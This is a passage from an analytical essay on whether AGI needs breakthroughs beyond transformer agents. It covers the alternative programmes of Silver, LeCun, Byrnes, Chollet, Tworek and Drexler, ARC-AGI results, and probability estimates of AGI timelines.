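The best example of his method is AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess. Its network looks at a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to explore what could happen next, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. After the game, training reduces

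loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term improves the predictions. The second teaches the network to choose at once the moves that previously took a search to find. The next search starts from a stronger network and finds better moves still, so the program can keep improving without a human teacher. In 2017 an earlier version of this method, AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days and then beat the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

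But Go has two advantages that most work lacks. The program knows the rules exactly, so it can search ahead without error. Every game also has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the program has something to learn from at the start. A network with random weights would never manage to repair a calendar app, so it would have no successes to learn from.

DeepMind's theorem-proving system, AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through RL, according to Silver and Sutton's essay. This supports the claim that experience can come to supply most of the data, but not the boldest part of Ineffable's plan, which is to start without human data.

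The plan seems to depend on simulation. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and that it could rediscover language, science and mathematics. A series of gradually harder environments might solve early failure, much as partial credit did in the Manufactoria experiments. But Sutton thinks any world that people build will be too small. He and Silver agree that agents should learn from experience but disagree about whether simulated experience is enough.

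### Predicting what matters

LeCun thinks the problem begins with text. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that about 2 million bytes a second reach the brain through the optic nerves. This comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

DeepSeek-R1's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 0.6 × 10^14 bytes at four bytes per token, so the child has already taken in twice as much. The comparison is suggestive but rough. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, so most of the visual data contains nothing new, and people blind from birth learn to reason well.

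He also argues that writing one token at a time lets errors build up. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula is correct, but reasoning models now often write correct answers of this length because RL taught them to notice mistakes and go back, so few errors are unrecoverable.

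His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that tried to predict a video of a tree-lined road pixel by pixel would waste most of its effort on the leaves, whose movements nobody can predict and no driver needs. A JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder E, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers that represents it. A second network, the predictor P, takes that list and an action a, and predicts the representation of the next scene y:

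error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

The encoder can then omit the leaves. But it could also give every scene the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, a common method is to make E′ a slowly updated copy of E rather than train it directly on the error.

With such a model, an agent can plan instead of learning by trial and reward. It predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead and picks the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun would use RL mainly when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the agent's estimate of how good a situation is.

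In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, his colleagues tested the idea with V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on only 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. They then used it to control arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, giving it pictures of the desired result. Without any reward or training on these tasks, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65 to 80% of the time.

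This is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but moving a cup is much simpler than folding laundry or making espresso, which Physical Intelligence's robots learned with the help of RL. People also had to do some of the planning by giving the arms pictures of intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper. LeCun's proposal includes a hierarchy of models that would plan at several levels, but that part is much less developed. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds world models.

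LeCun rejects token prediction, reliance on text and most use of RL, but his best-known system, V-JEPA 2, is itself a pretrained transformer.

### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes doubts that a model trained to imitate people picks up their way of learning, and he expects AGI to come from an algorithm closer to the brain's. In his 2022 essay series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a world model. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that produce rewards for things such as the taste of food or the company of friends.

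In his account, the learning part proposes a thought, such as getting up to open the fridge, and predicts what rewards would follow. If the predicted rewards are good, the thought stays and leads to action; otherwise another thought replaces it. When a prediction proves wrong, the connections that produced it change immediately. This is a kind of RL, but the world model, planning and learning run together for life, with no separate training stage.

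The existence of people shows that some such algorithm works. It may also be compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. The genome can't list the strength of each connection, so it has to specify a way of learning them. That method could still be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years and neuroscientists still dispute how uniform the cortex is.

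Byrnes has no results because he studies how to make such a system safe and isn't trying to build one. But his theory can be tested on other people's systems. If a transformer agent passed his linear algebra test, much of his case against the present design would fail.

### Acquiring skills efficiently

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he thinks AI researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure that efficiency. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one pair, scattered blue squares might fall until they rest on a grey line. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format with more complicated rules.

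ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number the median person took among those who finished it:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person on a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI can score at most 115% on a level, so finishing a few levels very fast can't make up for failing many others.

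The highest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to November 20, 2026, are close to the maximum on all three versions of ARC-AGI. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the scaffold. The lower figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on this year's competition.

| Version | Best model score | How people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5%, by several models | Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles, and online workers averaged 64% on a public set |
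| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8%, by GPT-6.2 | About half of attempts succeeded, and at least two people solved every puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% by GPT-6.2 Astra in a scaffold suited to it, 81.2% by Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard one | Players finished 42% of the public games they tried, and at least two people finished every game |

The 42% comes from adding up the games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, in which members of the public finished 145 of 342 attempts. It isn't on the same scale as the models' scores, because a model gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the median person who finished that level. That is considerably better than the average person does.

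Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. Models at that time could often tell what a single action did but still misunderstood the game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the same effect in an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game with the two settings enabled, while no leading model could get past the first level without them. The scaffold that preserves reasoning seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their thoughts after every move.

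ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. When it could also run code, it wrote a small program that modelled the game and searched for a plan. In a maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep trailing people in this kind of efficiency.

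These results count against the view that transformer agents can't form a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. They count less against LeCun's view, because the games follow exact rules that can easily be written as code, unlike the behavior of a crumpled shirt. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that the model built symbolic world models, which he had recommended for years. But he said nobody knew how robust the ability was. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Developers can also train a model on many similar games, which would make the test games less unfamiliar.

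Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its best run cost about $19,000. The hidden part of the test has at most 110 games, so each game cost at least $170, while the human testers earned about $13 a game.

### Searching for programs

Chollet argued that pretraining stores patterns and blends them, and that a new problem needs a new program. He was largely right about pretraining alone, since even in March 2026 base models that answered without reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1. He proposes searching for a program that reproduces all the examples, guided by a neural network. In 2025 he started a company, Ndea, to develop this approach.

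The network matters because there are so many possible programs. Suppose a puzzle language has 100 operations and the solution uses eight of them. Trying all 100^8, or 10^16, programs would take over 300 years at a million a second. If a network can narrow each choice to five likely operations, only 5^8, or 390,625, programs remain, and trying them all takes less than half a second.

Search without any neural network can solve some puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a symbolic program that looks for the shortest rule that fits the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, higher than either alone.

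Other teams had a language model write the programs. In SOAR, which won the second paper award at ARC Prize 2025, a model writes candidate programs, improves the promising ones and then trains on its own attempts. SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this kind of cycle a refinement loop and describes it as the main theme of that year. It also reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 this year.

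The leading entries did much better, with the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rising from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses several copies of an open language model with 176 billion weights. Each copy writes a program, runs it on the examples and corrects it, and another agent then reviews the copies' answers. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the agents test guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and save what they learn in files. The system never trains its weights on the test games, although one entry switched after six hours to weights already trained with RL. Frieder credits the result to many small choices rather than any single component.

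Program search has therefore done very well, but transformer agents do the searching. Chollet seems to have been right about the mechanism, but it came from scale and RL, as others had expected. The dispute will probably move to invention. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only applying known ones.

### Why Tworek changed his mind

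Tworek's doubts are interesting because he helped make RL work on language models. At OpenAI he thought that RL at a large scale was the last missing piece of AGI. He left in January 2026, and said in a podcast interview that models have no good way to learn from failure. A person who can't solve a problem tries something else, works out what went wrong and often gets unstuck, but when a model fails, more attempts seldom help and they leave the model itself unchanged. He said he wouldn't call a system AGI until it could work through such difficulties.

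GRPO has the same weakness in training, because the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, even when the failures are instructive. Tworek also called the training of today's models fragile, whereas human learning tends to correct itself.

A supporter of RL could answer that partial credit, better exploration and longer attempts each reduce the problem. Partial credit worked in the Manufactoria experiments, but people had to design it, and Tworek wants a learner that doesn't need such help.

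His company, Core Automation, is trying to replace more of the transformer agent than most of its rivals are. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is developing learning algorithms to go beyond both pretraining and RL, and network designs that should scale better than transformers. It hasn't said publicly how these work, so outsiders can evaluate only its criticism of current methods.

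The company also wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", with small teams of people directing capable agents. It would use transformer agents to invent their successor. If that succeeded, the first AGI might not contain a transformer, which would make the weak version of the claim false. People would still have to choose between the agents' ideas, and Tworek said in AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation* that "there is no way to outsource your understanding."

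### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each with a limited task. He argued that people were wrong to picture it as a single agent with its own long-term goals. To build a bridge, one service might turn the town's needs into a specification, several others might propose designs, another might look for faults, and people would choose. Together, the services could do any kind of work, because some of them would develop new services when people needed them.

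Today's teams of agents look partly like this. In Kimi K2.5, one model divides a task among helpers, and OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes. Each agent usually gets a limited job and stops when the job is done.

However, the agents in a team are usually copies of one general model, while Drexler's services would be separate specialised systems. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists for V4 but then distilled them into a single model. One general model is simpler to maintain, and less information is lost when work passes from one stage to the next. For example, the agent that found the faulty line in the calendar app was well placed to understand why two old tests then failed, while a separate testing service would have had to work that out from scratch.

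Drexler could reply that the services can share weights as long as each has a limited task and people decide how to combine them. That is reasonable, and it describes much of how companies use agents now. The description will become less accurate if agents take on projects that last for months and set most of their own tasks, which is what the companies are aiming for. His design is compatible with transformers, pretraining and RL, so the weak version of the claim could be entirely true if AI develops as he describes.

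### Where the critics disagree

These seven researchers contradict each other on the main questions, so they don't make a united case against the transformer agent. If one of their programmes reaches AGI first, most of the others will have been wrong about what was essential. They disagree about how much RL to use, since Silver wants it to do everything and LeCun wants as little of it as possible. Silver would also start without human data, which Javed doesn't object to using in large amounts. Tworek wants a better network design, though LeCun's colleagues were content with a transformer.

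Sutton, Byrnes and Tworek all think a system has to learn from its own successes and failures and retain what it learns. Sutton, LeCun and Byrnes also want it to learn a model of the world and plan with it. Transformer agents have started to do this in small worlds with exact rules, so recent results have weakened the objection about lasting learning the least.

If several of these programmes succeeded, the weak version would also still be at least partly true. Sutton's learning rules could in principle train a transformer that had started with human data. An AGI built on LeCun's plan might contain a large pretrained transformer but very little RL, so it would fail one part of the definition. An AGI built on Silver's plan would fail another part, because it would not be pretrained on human data, whatever network it used. Only Byrnes and Tworek hope to replace most of the recipe.

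| Programme | Transformer | Pretraining on human data | RL | Single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutton, Oak Lab | Leaves open | Accepts as a start | Keeps, and never stops it | Keeps, with many separate minds of one design |
| Silver, Ineffable Intelligence | Leaves open | Drops | Keeps as the source of all ability | Keeps |
| LeCun, world models | Keeps so far | Keeps, but mainly video | Mostly drops in favour of planning | Keeps |
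| Byrnes, brain-like learning | Drops | Drops as the main source of ability | Keeps, joined to a world model | Keeps |
| Chollet, program search | Keeps as a guide to the search | Keeps, but not as sufficient | Optional | Optional |
| Tworek, Core Automation | Wants to replace | Wants to go beyond | Wants to go beyond | Leaves open |
| Drexler, AI services | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |

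## If breakthroughs are needed, how far off is AGI?

Most people building other designs think at least one important idea is missing, and many AI researchers seem to agree. They often conclude from this that AGI must be a long way off, which follows only if such ideas take a long time to find.

### What researchers believe

The usual evidence is a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), one of the field's main professional societies. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. The main finding was that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

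Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, such as robots, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people. The sample may also lean towards older methods, since 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that symbolic techniques would make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires.

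It is also unclear what the 76% were rejecting. In early 2025, "current AI approaches" could have meant ever larger chatbots or also included the RL behind the first reasoning models, which were a few months old. Few respondents could have been thinking of today's agents. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, which is close to the strong version of the claim, while The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described it as being about language models in general, which is closer to the weak version. Someone who expected AGI to be a transformer agent with a new kind of memory could have answered "very unlikely" and still accepted the weak version.

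The wording of such questions can shift the answers by decades. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2047 when asked about automating tasks, but not until 2116 when asked about automating occupations. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that experts also gave a 25% chance that by 2032 AI could do every task better than a human. So researchers can doubt that scaling is enough and still think AGI could arrive fairly soon.

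These surveys came before the progress of 2026, which changed many forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that by early March her January forecast of the year's time horizons looked too cautious. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that on September 4 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was February 2033.

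But being right about the next year doesn't show that someone is right about AGI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups mostly disagree about what will happen after models do well on the benchmarks.

### How Kokotajlo and Irpan changed their dates

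Kokotajlo, whose 2021 forecast described transformer agents so well, now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI that he and his colleague Eli Lifland have given in the past. Their demanding definition of AGI requires an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

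| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo had concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than 5.5. He had also been impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one.

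In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added a simple way to forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it to write software. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the speedup minus one was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, until the spring of 2028. Two other methods, based on company revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates.

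This forecast assumes, without counting breakthroughs, that researchers will keep finding new ideas about as fast as they needed them in the past. If automated coding requires a kind of learning that present methods can't provide, the curve could flatten before it reaches 20. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

Alex Irpan, who later helped write Google DeepMind's safety plan, accounted more directly for the possibility of missing ideas. He defines AGI as AI that matches or beats people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2020 he gave it a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. In 2024 he changed the 10% date to 2028 and kept the other two.

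Irpan thought AGI would not take very long if scaling is enough. If it isn't, he thought researchers would need ideas far from current methods, which would take a while to find. The success of large models made him more confident that scaling is enough, so he moved the early dates in his forecast closer. He kept the late dates because scaling could still stop working.

Irpan also describes a mistake that should make anyone cautious about predicting breakthroughs. In 2020 he guessed that giving GPT-3 any notion of intent or agency would be a hard research problem, "much, much more difficult than it sounds". But an engineering improvement, fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, was enough to make a model behave as if it understood what users wanted. A model with 1.5 billion weights tuned this way did better than an untuned model with 175 billion.

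### Nine years since the transformer

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that even people who think AGI needs a whole new paradigm shouldn't assume it is far off. He used a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. If a years have passed since the last great advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one is

P(wait > t) = a / (a + t)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the gap lasts L years, we will wait more than t years when L is greater than a + t. This is equivalent to a/L, the fraction of the gap that has passed, being less than a / (a + t). If every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is a / (a + t).

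For the transformer, a is 9, so the chance of waiting more than three further years for another advance of that size is 9/12. That leaves a 25% chance that one arrives within three years, and the chance rises to 50% within nine. If AGI instead needs an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of it within about five years. He points out that people who think language models are enough expect AGI on roughly the same timescale.

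The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 27 years away, after 2053. Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't rule out AGI by 2030, but the formula supports a very long wait just as well.

Past advances are not much of a test of the rule. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Suppose that every year someone had used the rule to predict an advance within its 25% window. They would have been wrong every year through 1999 and right every year from 2000. They would therefore have been right about a quarter of the time, but the same would be true of a gap of any length. The rule's reliability today depends on whether 2026 is a typical moment in its gap.

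The median wait is probably shorter than nine years, because far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose the amount of research doubles every three years, and call the work done from 2017 to 2020 one unit. Researchers then did two units from 2020 to 2023 and four from 2023 to 2026, for a total of seven, and they will do another eight by 2029. If the rule applies to work done rather than to years, the median wait is the time needed to do another seven units, which is just under three years.

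On the other hand, the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this effect, so advances keep arriving at a fairly steady pace. He expects faster progress in AI because its research community is growing unusually fast, and he treats Lindy's law as an upper limit on the wait. This seems too confident, because most of the new researchers are improving transformer agents rather than looking for a replacement.

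The answer also depends on how big the missing breakthrough is. Khoja and Hiscott thought long-term memory would need one about as big as the first reasoning models, which appeared in 2024. Since that was only two years ago, the rule gives a 50% chance of another advance of that size by 2028.

A further difficulty is that the next great advance may not be the one AGI needs, and AGI may need more than one. Lindy's law can be extended to several advances, because the same formula results if they arrive at a steady but unknown rate and we start with no idea what the rate is. The chance of k advances within t years is then

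(t / (a + t))^k

The chance of getting three advances as big as the transformer is 0.25³, or 1.6%, within three years and 15% within ten years. It reaches 50% after about 35 years.

### Three breakthroughs, one after another or all at once

Smaller breakthroughs might come faster. The three landmarks on Alexander's list after 2010, from the transformer to the first reasoning models, took 14 years altogether, or about five years each. Suppose AGI needs three more advances that also take five years each on average, and that the chance of success is the same every year, however long the search has already lasted. The chance of finding a particular one within t years is

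1 − e^(−t/5)

which is 86% for ten years. If researchers can work on all three at once, and the searches don't affect each other, the chance of finding all of them is 0.86³, or 65%.

If each breakthrough has to wait for the one before, the chance is lower. With x = t/5, it is

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

The part after the minus sign is the chance of having found none, one or two by then. For ten years, x is 2, and the result is 32%.

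| Years from now | One breakthrough | Three in parallel | Three in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| 10 | 86% | 65% | 32% |
| 15 | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% | 76% |

The history of transformer agents suggests that at least some breakthroughs depend on earlier ones. RL on written reasoning, for example, could hardly have worked before large-scale pretraining. Likewise, an agent may need a way to retain new concepts before researchers can teach it to make long plans with them. But researchers can study planning before memory is perfect, so the answer is probably between the last two columns.

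The five-year average is the weakest part of the calculation. It counts whichever ideas turned out to matter, and a particular idea can take much longer. If researchers have ten equally hard open problems and solve the first after five years on average, any one problem chosen in advance takes 50 years on average. People who say AGI needs continual learning have chosen their problem in advance. More people probably work on continual learning than on a typical open problem, but it could still take well over five years on average. If each breakthrough takes nine years on average, the ten-year chances fall to 30% in parallel and 10% in sequence.

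The calculation also assumes that researchers either have a breakthrough or don't. Readers of Astral Codex Ten debated an agent that could learn on the job but needed 100 times as much repetition as a person. One thought AI would transform society well before it learned as fast as people do. Another replied that a worker who needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations instead of five or ten would be useless. The second reader is probably right about learning the habits of a single office, but not about common tasks, where thousands of copies of the agent could share what they learned.

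### What if AI does the research?

If AI doubled the speed of research, the average wait for each breakthrough would fall from 5 years to 2.5, and the chance of finding three in sequence within ten years would rise from 32% to 76%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, when Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development to an existing forecasting model in 2023, the median date for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043.

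METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI progress may already have doubled in speed, but that doesn't mean conceptual breakthroughs are arriving twice as fast. Suppose half of the five years is spent writing code and running experiments, and the other half working out which idea to try. If AI made the first half ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the wait would still be 2.75 years, and it would be 2.5 years even if coding and experiments took no time at all.

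So a lot depends on research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments. Models did poorly at this in Epoch AI's tests. But the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste tasks with checkable answers. It is unclear how much these results show about choosing a new paradigm, where nobody knows the right answer for years.

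Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how quickly AI's research taste will improve. The AI Futures Project reports that replacing Kokotajlo's estimate with Lifland's, and changing nothing else, lengthens the time from an automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Both figures are short because the model assumes that AI will make most of the remaining discoveries. If AI can't do research well without the missing breakthrough, people will have to find it at closer to the pace of research without AI's help.

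### Computers and money

Turning a new idea into AGI would probably take time. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have huge data centres, so a laboratory that believed in a new idea could quickly test it at full size. In the example with three breakthroughs in sequence, a five-year delay after the last one would cut the chance of AGI within ten years from 32% to 8%, while a one-year delay would cut it only to 27%.

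This is an advantage over 2017, but one year may be optimistic. A design that learns one experience at a time might run inefficiently on chips bought for current methods, and its early results might be disappointing, as Javed expects for his own approach.

The money may also slow the search for breakthroughs. In 2020 Irpan imagined a way AGI could arrive early, in which profits from a popular AI product paid for larger models while researchers concentrated on a few methods known to scale. He thought this was unlikely, but in 2024 he wrote that all of this had happened. He now expected companies to push transformers much further than any other design in the history of machine learning.

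Alexander thinks this concentration does little harm. He argues that companies don't need a new paradigm while scaling works. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try existing proposals, after which progress would resume. Laboratories would search harder after a stall, but a few months seems too short if those proposals are immature. For example, Sutton published his method for learning step sizes in 1992, and no one has yet shown that it works in a large language model.

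Suppose concentration on one design lowers the chance of finding each breakthrough to an average of 10% a year for five years, then scaling stalls and the chance rises to 30%. The chance of finding three in sequence within ten years is still 32%, because the yearly rate still averages 20% over the decade. But the chance of finding them within five years falls from 8% to 1.4%. Concentration could therefore make AGI by the early 2030s much less likely without changing the odds for the late 2030s.

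Google DeepMind and several well-funded startups are already searching for breakthroughs, without waiting to see whether progress on the present design stalls. The search is therefore unlikely to stop completely, though companies still spend far less on it than on the present design.

### When one breakthrough helps with another

The parallel calculation assumed that solving one problem has no effect on the others. If one idea solved all three, the ten-year chance would be 86%. A partial overlap is more likely. For example, continual learning might help a model build new concepts on old ones without making it better at judging its own work.

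The timing of the breakthroughs is also linked, because nobody knows how hard this kind of research is in general. Suppose there is an even chance that each breakthrough takes 2.5 years on average or that each takes 10. If researchers have to make them one after another, the chance of having all three within ten years is 76% in the fast case and 8% in the slow one, for an average of 42%. If researchers can pursue all three at once, the average is 60%. In this example, whether the breakthroughs have to come in order matters less than how long each one takes.

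The timing of the first breakthrough would therefore be good evidence of when to expect the rest. If researchers worked on the first of the three for five years without success, the probability of the slow case would rise from 50% to 82%. If they solved continual learning next year, that probability would fall to about 25%. AGI in the early 2030s would then look much more likely, even to someone who still thought two ideas were missing.
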